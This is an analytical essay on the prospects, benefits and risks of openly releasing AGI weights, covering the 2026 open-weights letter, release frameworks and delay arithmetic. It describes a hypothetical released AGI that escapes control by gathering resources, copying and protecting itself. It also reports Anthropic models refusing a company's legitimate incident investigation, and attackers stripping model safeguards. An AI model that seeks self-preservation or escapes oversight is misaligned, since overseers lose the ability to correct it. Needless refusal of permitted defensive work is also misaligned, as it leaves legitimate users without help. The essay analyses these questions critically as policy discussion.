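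A disaster could create the political will that forecasters don't see today, and the blogger Scott Alexander has predicted a ban once open AI causes harm. But a ban could keep AGI from ever being openly released only if the disaster came first, caused by a weaker open model or by an AGI that was still closed.

Such a ban might not last. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and by February 1975 they had replaced the pause with safety guidelines. According to Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, American campaigns against strong encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021 never led to an outright ban. None of these cases followed a catastrophe, so governments might act more firmly after one. But fear would fade as people came to rely on AI at work and at home, and countries that had escaped the disaster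 would have less reason to keep the ban.

#### An AGI that stops the others

The first developer to have an AGI, or its government, might use it to prevent anyone else from getting one, by monitoring research everywhere or disabling other people's chips. Such a block could last longer than a treaty because it wouldn't depend on other countries' consent. It would also leave only one owner, and an owner with a 0.1 per cent chance of publishing its AGI each year has about a 90 per cent chance of keeping it private for a century.

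The owner of the first AGI would need a very large lead to stop others from building their own. A developer six months ahead would have only that long to stop well-equipped rivals, some protected by nuclear-armed states. That looks possible only if the AGI quickly improves itself or its owner's weapons. Even then, the owner could still publish it, and might see no harm in releasing an early version once its newer systems could contain any misuse.

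If AGI is built, there is probably about a one-in-ten chance that no system of that level ever becomes public. This assumes a 30 per cent chance that governments or a dominant owner block every other route to release, and a one-in-three chance that the block then lasts indefinitely. Both numbers are guesses, and the second has less support because no comparable control on a technology has had to last more than a few decades. AGI may also never be built. The expert panel's forecast leaves a 20 per cent chance that AGI, on the panel's strict definition, will not exist by 2100.

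## What speaks for releasing AGI, and what against?

If anyone builds an AGI, someone will probably publish one eventually. Most arguments about whether that would be good come from debates about today's models, and several of them change when the model is an AGI.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3 made those debates more urgent. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model's near-frontier performance alarmed Silicon Valley. The Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation.

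On 24 July 2026, a group of companies led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. PPC Land, a trade news site, counted 77 signatories at first. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270, including Meta, Amazon, SpaceX and CrowdStrike. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

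The letter's signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition, give customers more control and help defenders. They accept that a developer loses control of published weights, but don't think prohibition is the right response. The letter doesn't mention AGI. The signatories recommend keeping frontier-scale models for the hardest problems and using cheaper, specialised ones for everything else, so OpenAI and Google could sign without promising to publish their best systems. The letter shows broad support for open models but much less support for an open AGI.

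Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression. He argued that open weights are irrelevant to that fear because the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret for its own army.

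Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will not behave as intended. He thinks open models may pose a greater risk of this than closed ones. But he rejected a ban on American businesses using open models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks. He asked instead for limits on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests could restrict an AGI far more than his rejection of a ban suggests, because an AGI might well fail them once the testers had removed its refusals.

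Critics saw a commercial motive. A week earlier, White House adviser David Sacks had claimed that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Both sides have commercial interests, which do not settle whether their arguments are right. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and many other signatories host open models or build products on them.

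### Keeping power out of a few hands

If a single company had the only AGI, it could sell or withhold the work of millions of experts, and a government in the same position might gain a lasting military advantage. Releasing the AGI could prevent both by giving everyone the same system. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) add in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that closed developers alone decide what their models may do, even though people increasingly rely on these models for information. Users of an open model can set different limits.

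The best reply is that equal access to a file doesn't give people equal power. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), pointed out that when everyone has the same algorithms, advantage depends on computing power and data. If an AGI needed 16 chips, as Kimi K3 does, the owner of a million chips could run 62,500 copies, while a small business that rented 16 could run one. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* adds that publication can strengthen the original developer, which can build outsiders' improvements into its own products and recruit people who already know its tools.

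A release would also give the AGI to the governments that Amodei fears. They could modify it however they liked, run it on their own servers, and keep any improvements secret.

For professional-level AGI, the argument for release still holds in part, because any firm could buy expert work at roughly the cost of computing and no single company could cut off the supply. But the owners of the largest data centres would still gain most. Release is also most likely after several companies have started selling comparable systems, when it is least needed to widen access.

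Releasing research-level AGI could have the opposite effect. Whoever had the most chips could use the published system to do the most research and build a better one first. Release would then take power from the original developer and might give it to whichever company or state had the most hardware.

### Control for users

The letter's signatories also want organisations to be able to keep their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier. Kapoor and colleagues add that users can keep the same version of an open model for as long as they like, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire theirs. A government order can also cut users off from a closed model, as happened with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

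Many users would still depend on a hosting company to run something as large as an AGI, but they could switch hosts and keep the same model. A closed developer could offer some of this independence by letting approved customers run its model on their own machines, though each extra copy would increase the risk of a leak.

This argument gets stronger with professional-level AGI. A company that had replaced its accountants with a closed AGI couldn't rehire them quickly if the service stopped. However, it would only need a substitute that could do the accounts, and a system a year behind the frontier might be good enough. Independence is therefore a better reason to have an open AGI eventually than to publish the first AGI.

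### Outside scrutiny and safety research

Outsiders can find faults that a developer has missed or would prefer to ignore. Some of this work requires access to the weights, especially interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. A closed model's safety filters can also hinder research. Kapoor and colleagues cite research that simulated human behaviour online, including abusive speech, which most closed models would have suppressed.

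One reason Bostrom gave for involving outsiders is that developers can deceive themselves more easily about whether their AI is safe than about what it can do, because tests of ability give clearer feedback. If so, outsiders would improve safety work more than they would improve the AI's abilities.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argues instead that developers can provide most of these benefits without publishing the weights, and it proposes an alternative for each benefit. The paper comes close to discussing AGI directly, because it covers models that often match or surpass people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. It concludes that some of these models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially".

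| Benefit of open release | Alternative | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Independent auditors, staged release, rewards for reporting faults | Testing without the developer's consent |
| Safety research | Special research access, approved downloads | Free choice of what to study |
| New applications | Add-ons that the developer or an auditor reviews first | Speed, and uses the reviewer dislikes |
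| Shared control | Public deliberation, democratically chosen boards, regulation | A copy that nobody can take back |

The paper acknowledges that the alternatives have weaknesses. If developers choose their own auditors, they can pick lenient ones. Independent researchers may do good work, but only on subjects for which the developer grants them access. A separate body could decide who gets access, but someone would have to give it power over the developers. Rewarding outsiders for reporting problems has a mixed record. An early OpenAI trial brought in more than 1,500 reports on ChatGPT, but few described problems that OpenAI's testers hadn't already noticed.

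Safety researchers also need enough computing power to study a large model. The paper argued in 2023 that interpretability methods were not yet ready for the largest models, so publishing those models would help less than people hoped. That judgement may no longer hold.

An AGI would need more scrutiny than any current model, but publishing it would be a poor way to start, because if outsiders then found a dangerous flaw, every existing copy would still have it. The need for scrutiny is therefore mainly a reason to give independent researchers the weights, and enough computing power to study them, before anyone decides whether to release the model publicly.

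### Attack and defence

The signatories argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. In an example from the same month, AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents ran on a combination of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one that OpenAI had not released.

To work out what had happened, Hugging Face's staff had to feed an AI model large numbers of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company complained that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy", in a passage quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The staff switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and finished in hours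 what would usually have taken days. They ran it on their own machines, so no stolen passwords or attack data left the company's systems.

Closed developers can answer that the refusals were a mistake in their access rules, which they can correct without publishing any weights. The Next Web describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations early use of the company's cyber models to find and repair flaws. Such a scheme helps a small company that has never applied when it discovers a break-in less than it helps an organisation that joined before an attack.

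The Hugging Face case is also a weak argument for publishing an AGI as soon as it exists, though it is a good one for keeping today's open models available. The staff needed a capable model that would do the work, and GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation even though it was several months behind the best closed models.

#### Misuse of open models

Attackers use open models too. CrowdStrike, one of the letter's signatories, described hackers' use of a DeepSeek model in October 2026, but its account doesn't establish how many of the attacks would have failed without such a model. CrowdStrike's earlier *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) found that attackers also hijack companies' own language models, in one campaign sending nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Keeping model weights closed would therefore not stop criminals from using AI.

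An AGI would give attackers much more, since anyone with enough chips could run many skilled hackers at once. The same system could inspect and repair software for defenders. To judge which side gains more from a publication, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* uses five factors from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. Applied to an open AGI, they suggest different answers for hacking and biology:

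| Factor | Hacking | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get the ability anyway? | Often, from weaker models and existing tools | Less often, if the AGI works out steps that no source explains |
| Can they make use of it? | Yes, with a computer and a target | Only with materials and laboratory work |
| Will many people help with defence? | Yes, programmers everywhere | Fewer, because the work is specialised |
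| Does a good remedy exist? | Usually a repair to the software | Perhaps a vaccine or drug, after development |
| How fast can it reach people? | Hours or days, if they install updates | Months or years |

Amodei's objection to the letter is mainly about biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He gives Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, as an example. The difficulty of laboratory work would still stop many would-be attackers, and it is uncertain how much AI helps them with it. But an AGI that matched professional virologists could correct many of the mistakes that now make such attacks fail.

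The case for giving defenders AGI therefore holds for hacking if they get the system early enough to fix vulnerable software. It is much weaker for biology. Any release would affect both fields, because nobody can publish an AGI's ability to repair software while reliably removing its knowledge of biological viruses.

### No recall

Nobody can recall published weights, so a mistaken release could not be undone. Developers may also release a model without knowing everything it can do. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* notes that people sometimes discover new abilities in a model many months after its release, by finding better ways to question it or connecting it to other software. An ordinary software update usually protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model may protect other people by limiting what the user can do, so users have less reason to install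 it.

Supporters of release can reply that permanence is part of the benefit. Scientists can repeat old experiments on exactly the same model, and no later owner or government can take a useful model away from everyone. This argument is good when the worst likely outcome is mild. But an AGI has a wider range of possible outcomes, and pre-release tests would reveal less about it because no one would have observed a comparable system in ordinary use. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for an AGI than for any current model.

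### Loss of control

AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) argues that people would not keep control of a released AGI, though the arguments so far assume they would. Someone would soon remove the system's safeguards, as users did with Llama 2 for about $200 in server fees. The AGI could then open accounts, earn money and rent computers to run more copies of itself. More resources help with almost any goal, so it would tend to gather them, protect itself and improve its own design. The essay compares a released AGI to an invasive species such as the cane toad, which people introduced and then couldn't remove.

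The essay also describes a slower route, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. Companies and governments would hand more and more decisions to AGIs because AGIs could decide faster and at lower cost. By the time people wanted to take those decisions back, no human institution would have the power to do so.

The essay's first step is well supported, but the later ones are less certain. A system can be very capable without pursuing a long-term goal, and the essay gives little reason to think an AGI would pursue one, beyond resources being generally useful. An AGI would also need many chips, whose owners could look for it and shut it off. The gradual route doesn't depend on open weights, because companies could hand the same decisions to closed systems they rent.

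Concordia AI and Z.ai reach a very different conclusion. In the framework by Tse and colleagues, they leave loss of control off the list of risks that open release makes worse, because they find "no substantial evidence" that it does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. They still treat loss of control as a danger and adopt limits on it for models in general. Z.ai, unlike Concordia AI, has a commercial interest in this judgement.

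Their claim describes the evidence fairly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on closed models, so secrecy doesn't guarantee control. But nobody has released an AGI, so there would be no direct evidence yet even if the danger were severe. The framework also warns that flaws in a popular open model can spread to many products and make them fail together.

If an AGI were released openly, more people could cause it to slip out of control, some of them deliberately, and nobody could stop it by switching off one developer's servers. This is a serious risk for professional-level AGI, but defenders would have comparable systems and hardware would limit how fast copies spread. It is the strongest objection to releasing a research-level AGI, because such a system could redesign itself in ways that no earlier test had covered.

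### How openness could tighten the race

A release could also cause harm before any AGI exists, by changing how developers compete. Bostrom made the fullest argument for this in 2017, before today's large language models. He used "openness" mainly to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Publishing weights goes further in one respect, because it gives people the finished system.

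#### Why the short term looks good

Bostrom expected openness to be beneficial at first. One person's use of an algorithm doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so free sharing brings existing technology to more people at little cost. The longer-term effect is harder to predict. Companies that can't profit from exclusive ideas may spend less on research, but they also waste less effort repeating each other's work and negotiating over patents. His best guess was that a somewhat more open developer would speed up progress, and that faster progress would do more good than harm for some time.

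He then considered AI at or above human level, which raises two problems. The control problem is how to make such a system do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who have it to use it for the common good. Openness affects both mainly by narrowing the gap between competitors.

#### Pauses and slower, safer systems

Suppose a developer has a working AGI but needs another six months to build and test its controls. It can take that time if it has a long lead, but in a close race, pausing would let someone less careful get ahead. If open developers trailed a professional-level AGI by six to twelve months, its owner would just about have time for this pause before they caught up, unless it had already published everything it knew.

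The same problem arises if safety makes a system less useful. In Bostrom's example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept the slower speed for a while and look for a better method, but one with close rivals would lose its customers or its military advantage. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without adequate controls.

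A common reply is that many competing AGIs would keep one another in check, but Bostrom doubted this. AIs that share a design may share a flaw, and openness encourages developers to copy designs. The worry is stronger for published weights, since thousands of systems could be built from a single file. Separate AIs can also interact in ways nobody planned, as simple trading programs did in the 2010 "flash crash" on American stock markets.

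#### Who would win an open race

Openness makes it less likely that a small group keeps all the benefits of AI, and Bostrom counted this in its favour. But it might also help a small group to win. In a simple model from his notes, building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds each idea at a constant rate. If a lone researcher has probability *p* of finding any one idea in time and a large team has probability *q*, the team's advantage when both work in secret is:

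(q ÷ p)ᵏ

If a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding a given idea, a team of ten has a chance of about 65 per cent. When five ideas are needed, the team is about 11,700 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If other researchers have already published four of the ideas, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows how publication helps small groups when ideas are scarce. When hardware is scarce, openness helps those who already have money and chips.

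He also worried that many independent holders of advanced AI would find it hard to agree on anything. If a future technology makes attack much easier than defence, the world may need strong coordination to survive, and fewer holders would make coordination easier. People who distrust concentrated power will see such coordination as a danger, because it could also entrench a bad government.

#### Promises to share

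One argument in Bostrom's analysis favours openness all the way to AGI. If developers believed that they would share in the benefits of AGI even if they lost the race, they would have less reason to cut corners. A credible promise to release AGI could therefore make the race less intense, but the promise would have to be hard to break. Bostrom considered starting open and closing later, which would bring the early benefits of openness without the late risks, but saw that rivals would then have no reason to trust the promise. OpenAI and Meta have since followed roughly that path with their flagship models.

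Bostrom's overall judgement depends on whose interests count. People alive today might gain from faster progress, because some would otherwise die before the benefits arrived. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a permanent catastrophe, and on that view Bostrom thought a tighter race would probably be harmful. He favoured openness about safety methods, goals and governance, which gives rivals little help in building a stronger system.

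Closed developers already compete closely, so publication would not create the race that Bostrom feared. Publication would matter more for research-level AGI, because without it the leader might gain enough of a lead to pause. This argument assumes that the leader would use its lead for safety, which is not guaranteed.

### Marginal risk and the first AGI

Many of these disagreements come down to what people would compare a release with. Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step test of marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds:

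1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. A study might show, for example, that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, but not check whether the same information is on the internet. In their own analysis in early 2024, they judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because they knew of no successful malicious use of open models for that purpose. They judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open image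 models had made these much easier to produce and defences were poor.

The result on software flaws is now out of date. Z.ai's models have found thousands of flaws, and hackers have used DeepSeek's models. Kapoor and colleagues also assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers. That assumption would no longer hold if an AGI at the frontier were released openly, because both sides could download it on the same day.

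The test also has acknowledged limits. It doesn't compare risks with benefits, account for unforeseen dangers, or cover AI takeover scenarios. The last two are among the main reasons to worry about AGI, so a release could pass the test and still be a mistake.

#### Why the first release is different

The choice of comparison matters most for the first system of its kind. OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss on the grounds that comparable open models already existed, but the developer of the first open AGI could not make that argument. A fair comparison would be with weaker open models and with closed AGIs whose developers can refuse requests and ban users. Almost all the dangerous abilities that an AGI has and those weaker models lack would count as new.

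If anyone with an account could already get a closed AGI to help with an attack, publishing a similar one would add much less risk than if the closed system's developer detected and stopped most misuse. Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since users can sometimes get around their safeguards too.

After the first release, the result would change. A second open AGI of similar ability would add little, because attackers could already use the first. Each later developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, even if the total had become very large. The same thing can happen gradually. If each of ten releases raised the risk by only 5 per cent over the one before, the tenth would leave it 63 per cent higher than at the start:

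1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

A developer that compares its model only with the latest open release would miss that total. For a first AGI, the comparison also has to include the world before the recent releases and the defences people have had time to build since. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* says that a model too dangerous to publish may become safe enough later, as society grows more resilient and safety methods improve. An AGI that fails the test when it is built could therefore pass a few years later with the same weights.

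## Which openness policy fits when the answers are uncertain?

Governments and developers have to choose a policy on open release before they know when AGI will arrive or whether anyone will publish it. An unrestricted release of professional-level AGI by the end of 2031 looks unlikely, with a chance of roughly one in eight. If someone builds an AGI, the chance that nobody ever publishes one looks about the same. A policy that works only if release comes early, or only if it never comes, would therefore be risky.

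An early release would make preparation urgent. Hospitals and water companies can take years to replace old software, and no country could build vaccine plants in the months between a closed AGI and an open one. A late release would leave time to learn from how people use weaker open models, provided someone collects the evidence. If AGI is never released openly, attention would shift to whom the owners of closed systems serve, who can inspect them, and what happens to customers they turn away.

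Expecting a release too early is also a less serious mistake for a government than expecting it too late, because a release cannot be undone. A government that prepares 15 years too early spends some money sooner than it needed to, but its defences still help against weaker models.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must choose between publishing it now and testing it for longer. Waiting pays if:

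d × q × (1 − r) × L > B × D

- *q* is the chance that publication would cause serious harm.
- *d* is the chance that testing during the delay would reveal the danger, if there is one.
- *r* is the chance that an equivalent model becomes public anyway.
- *L* is the loss if the harm happens.
- *B* is the yearly benefit of publication, and *D* is the delay in years.

The left side is the expected loss that waiting avoids, and the right side is the benefit that people go without. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss is 100, the yearly benefit is 1, the delay is half a year and the chance of detection is 50 per cent. If nobody else is about to publish an equivalent (r = 0), waiting is better whenever the chance of serious harm exceeds 1 per cent. If an equivalent has a 90 per cent chance of appearing anyway, that threshold rises to 10 per cent.

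The same arithmetic suggests when to stop waiting. If the developer starts with q at 10 per cent and six months of tests find nothing, q falls to about 5.3 per cent:

0.10 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.053

With r = 0, that is still above the threshold, so the developer should keep testing. Three more clean rounds would bring q down to 2.7, 1.4 and then 0.7 per cent, and the developer could publish after two years. But this assumes that each round independently has a 50 per cent chance of finding the danger, and repeated tests tend to miss the same things.

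The chance of detection, d, may be the hardest number to estimate. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. If d is only 0.1, the threshold for a six-month delay rises from 1 to 5 per cent, because such weak tests rarely change the decision.

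That result doesn't make it safe to publish a model after weak tests. The rule compares publishing now with publishing after a delay, so it applies only if the model is worth publishing at all. With q at 4 per cent, the expected loss equals four years of benefits. If a better model will replace this one within two years, the developer shouldn't publish it, even if they would learn little by waiting.

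#### What else the rule leaves out

The chance of an equivalent release reduces the benefit of releasing this model as well as the harm. If people can already download a similar model, they lose little while this developer waits. Multiplying the benefit by 1 − r as well would cancel the effect and return the threshold to 1 per cent. The higher threshold is right only if the equivalent will arrive after the delay, or if this model offers something the other one doesn't.

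Developers' estimates of r can also be self-fulfilling. If three companies each publish because they expect the other two to, all three will have predicted correctly, even though none of them asked whether they could all have waited.

The rule counts everyone's gains and losses, not only the developer's. If a developer kept a fifth of the benefit and bore a fiftieth of the loss, it would wait only if the chance of harm exceeded 10 per cent, while the public would want it to wait if the chance exceeded 1 per cent. This difference is a reason to give someone outside the company a say in the decision.

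Finally, the rule stops being useful when the possible loss is enormous. If L is 10,000, waiting is the better choice whenever q exceeds 0.01 per cent, and nobody can estimate a probability that small. For a research-level AGI, where the worst outcome may be permanent, almost any estimate of q would favour waiting. The practical question is then what evidence would justify ending the wait.

### Zones and red lines

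Concordia AI and Z.ai addressed that question in their framework of November 2026. Instead of a single probability of harm, Tse and colleagues use four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** covers where people run the model and who oversees them. After publication it could be almost anywhere, with no oversight.
- **Threat source** covers who or what might cause harm. Those who might misuse a model range from ordinary users with ready-made bypass tools to groups with as much expertise and computing power as the developer.
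- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do at its most dangerous, after a well-resourced group has fine-tuned it.
- **Societal resilience** is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance through better cyber defences or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed the fourth. An open model crosses it at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor or block users.

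The result places the model in the green, yellow or red zone. The developer publishes a green-zone model, restricts or stages the release of a yellow-zone model, and suspends a red-zone model. A green-zone model must be acceptably safe even in versions without safeguards. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only hosting platforms, defenders and governments can respond.

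In the yellow zone, the companion framework relies on identity checks, content filters and monitoring for closed models, all of which disappear once the weights are public. A developer could therefore offer a yellow-zone AGI to approved users or through a hosted service, but could publish it safely only if further evidence or stronger defences moved it into the green zone.

The developer makes the decision, although Tse and colleagues recommend outside audits with full access to the weights. The evidence should include attempts to fine-tune the model for harm and comparisons with tools people already have. But the framework has no formula for combining the four dimensions, so two careful reviewers could put the same AGI in different zones.

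If a developer in another country publishes first, the next release looks less risky compared with existing tools. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter ones for models well below it. An open AGI that trailed the best closed system by a year might get lighter checks, even though it could still help someone attack a hospital. The red lines are meant to catch such a model, and developers should also periodically review whether many small increases in risk have added up.

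#### DeepSeek's relative levels

DeepSeek's founder ruled out a switch to closed models in 2024, but the company now sets conditions for publishing its strongest models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The policy, released on 3 December 2026, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes three levels, and the Russian business magazine Inc. adds details of the second and third.

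| Level | Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | The standard risk assessment |
| L2 | Level with them or better, but below the frontier | Further assessment and approval by an ethics committee, possibly with a staged release |
| L3 | At the frontier or beyond | A documented margin of safety before a red line |

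If an L3 model lacks that margin, DeepSeek can delay it, publish a different version or limit some of its abilities. It can still sell access to the model, because it assesses hosted services separately. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that the company will test models meant for download with its service's protections switched off, which is a sensible minimum.

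The ethics committee's members, of whom there are at least seven, all come from DeepSeek's own management and teams. However, the company commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate a version of V4 Pro, and Concordia published the results in November. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. The same article cites an October count by SemiAnalysis, which found that nine leading Chinese companies had published safety test results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6 per cent). Compared with that record, even a committee of insiders with written rules is an improvement.

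DeepSeek's levels depend on what other developers have already published. The first open AGI would probably be an L3 model and face the most demanding assessment. Once an American or another Chinese company had published a stronger model, DeepSeek could classify a similar system as L1 and release it after the standard assessment. DeepSeek's rule, like Moonshot's on hacking, can therefore delay the first release but does little to delay a second.

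### Tiers set by public bodies

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, define the tiers with outside specialists in fields such as biosecurity. A developer would then have to show that its model is safe enough for the tier it wants.

One format for this is a safety case, which Britain's AI Security Institute has been developing. The developer makes precise claims about the model, for example that a novice could not use it to produce a known pathogen, and supports each with evidence and argument. Reviewers can then challenge a particular step instead of debating whether the model seems dangerous.

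Most models could still be fully open. For a more dangerous model with clear scientific value, approved researchers could download the weights under security rules like those of the UK Biobank, which holds health data on volunteers. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can use the model but not copy it. If no level of access is safe, Özcan and colleagues conclude that the model "must not be released at all", even if that leaves most of the world without access.

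This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and for an AGI it might be impossible to meet. If tests can reveal danger but can't establish safety, a strict reviewer could refuse every application. Specialists also disagree about the evidence. In 2025 the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. But RAND, which looked at language models, treated the danger as far more urgent than the National Academies, which looked mainly at specialised biological tools.

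National standards would also differ. Özcan and colleagues note that Singapore's institute focuses on applications, while Britain's focuses on frontier risks. They describe how Anthropic tightened its precautions for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because of possible weapons risks, while an updated DeepSeek R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks, was free to download. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons risks, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But refusing a release in one country achieves little if a developer elsewhere can publish an equivalent model without review. The proposal therefore depends on national institutes, including one in China, recognising common tests.

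### Release in stages

A developer can gather some of the missing evidence by widening access in stages. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American company Thinking Machines, explains most clearly what each stage is for. The company published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026.

1. Defenders get early access through a service, so they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.
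2. Approved defenders can fine-tune the model on the company's servers to build tools that detect or block attacks.
3. Approved safety researchers examine the weights and internal workings.
4. The public gets monitored access, which shows how people try to misuse the model.
5. The company publishes the weights if the evidence supports it.

The company doesn't assume that the sequence must end in publication. It also leaves the hardest questions open: what evidence justifies the next stage, what should stop the process, and how to measure whether society is ready. Without answers, a developer can announce stages and then move through them on a timetable that suits its marketing. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers set limits on acceptable risk and check them before each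 decision to proceed. For an AGI, the developer should write those limits down before the first stage, when it has less to lose by stopping.

Staging has a benefit that the delay rule misses, because defenders can reduce the loss even when tests reveal nothing. If preparation cuts the loss by a share *s*, the rule for r = 0 becomes:

[d + (1 − d) × s] × q × L > B × D

With a weak test (d = 0.1) and no preparation, a six-month delay is worthwhile when q exceeds 5 per cent. If defenders can halve the loss in that time, the threshold falls to about 0.9 per cent. Preparation therefore matters most when tests are poor, as they are likely to be for an AGI. Halving the loss may be plausible for hacking but is much less so for biological attacks.

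Preparation also keeps some of its value if a foreign developer publishes first, because repaired software is safer against any model. But the stages have to be short enough to finish before a competitor publishes an equivalent model. If that is three months away, a one-year programme is too slow, and the developer would do better to give defenders broad access at once than to spend those months approving a few of them.

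Thinking Machines makes a good point about that stage, although it has a commercial interest because it sells a fine-tuning service. Hosted fine-tuning offers much of what people want from open weights, while letting the provider watch for misuse and cut a user off. It carries more risk than ordinary access but less than publishing the weights.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

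Most of the proposals so far would slow releases down. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would make American releases more regular. It proposes that Congress protect AI companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security. In return, companies that used this safe harbour would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had assessed the risks.

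The companies have wanted such protection for some time. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Just Security reports that the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the same fear of breaking antitrust law and argues that cooperation could prevent a race to the bottom on safety. For AGI, cooperation might include warning each other about a dangerous ability or an attempt to steal weights.

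The other half of the exchange responds to China's lead in open models. The Manhattan Institute cites Hugging Face figures for the year to February 2026, in which Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads and American models for 36.5 per cent. It attributes this gap to unpredictable American releases, since a business can't plan around a model that may have no successor. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority.

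Better American models would protect ordinary users more than they would hinder attackers. In American government tests from 2025, hijacking attempts succeeded on average 12 times as often against agents built on DeepSeek's models as against agents built on leading American ones. A hospital would benefit from a model that resists hijacking, but a criminal can remove the safeguards from an American model too.

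The exchange would suit an AGI only under narrow conditions. The Manhattan Institute accepts that each model must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developers' intellectual property. It believes that some models can meet all three conditions, but that the range may be small. An AGI might fall outside that range for years, and the companies would then meet their obligation by publishing weaker models.

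A schedule also creates awkward incentives. If a company lost its protection whenever a model failed the evaluation, evaluators would be under pressure to pass the model. But if failure excused the company from publishing, the company would have little reason to make the model safe enough to pass. Congress could reduce the problem by letting the company publish a less capable model instead.

Moonshot and DeepSeek both judge new models partly by what others have already released, so each American release that beat the Chinese alternatives would make Chinese companies feel free to publish stronger models. If they did, the next American model would have to be stronger again. This exchange might bring forward the release that the risk evaluations are meant to control.

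### A ban

Blanket bans had few public supporters in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that even companies on opposite sides of the July dispute opposed them. A ban is simple because a government can apply it to a whole category without testing each model. The main fault of this approach is that it would cover thousands of harmless models to stop a few dangerous ones.

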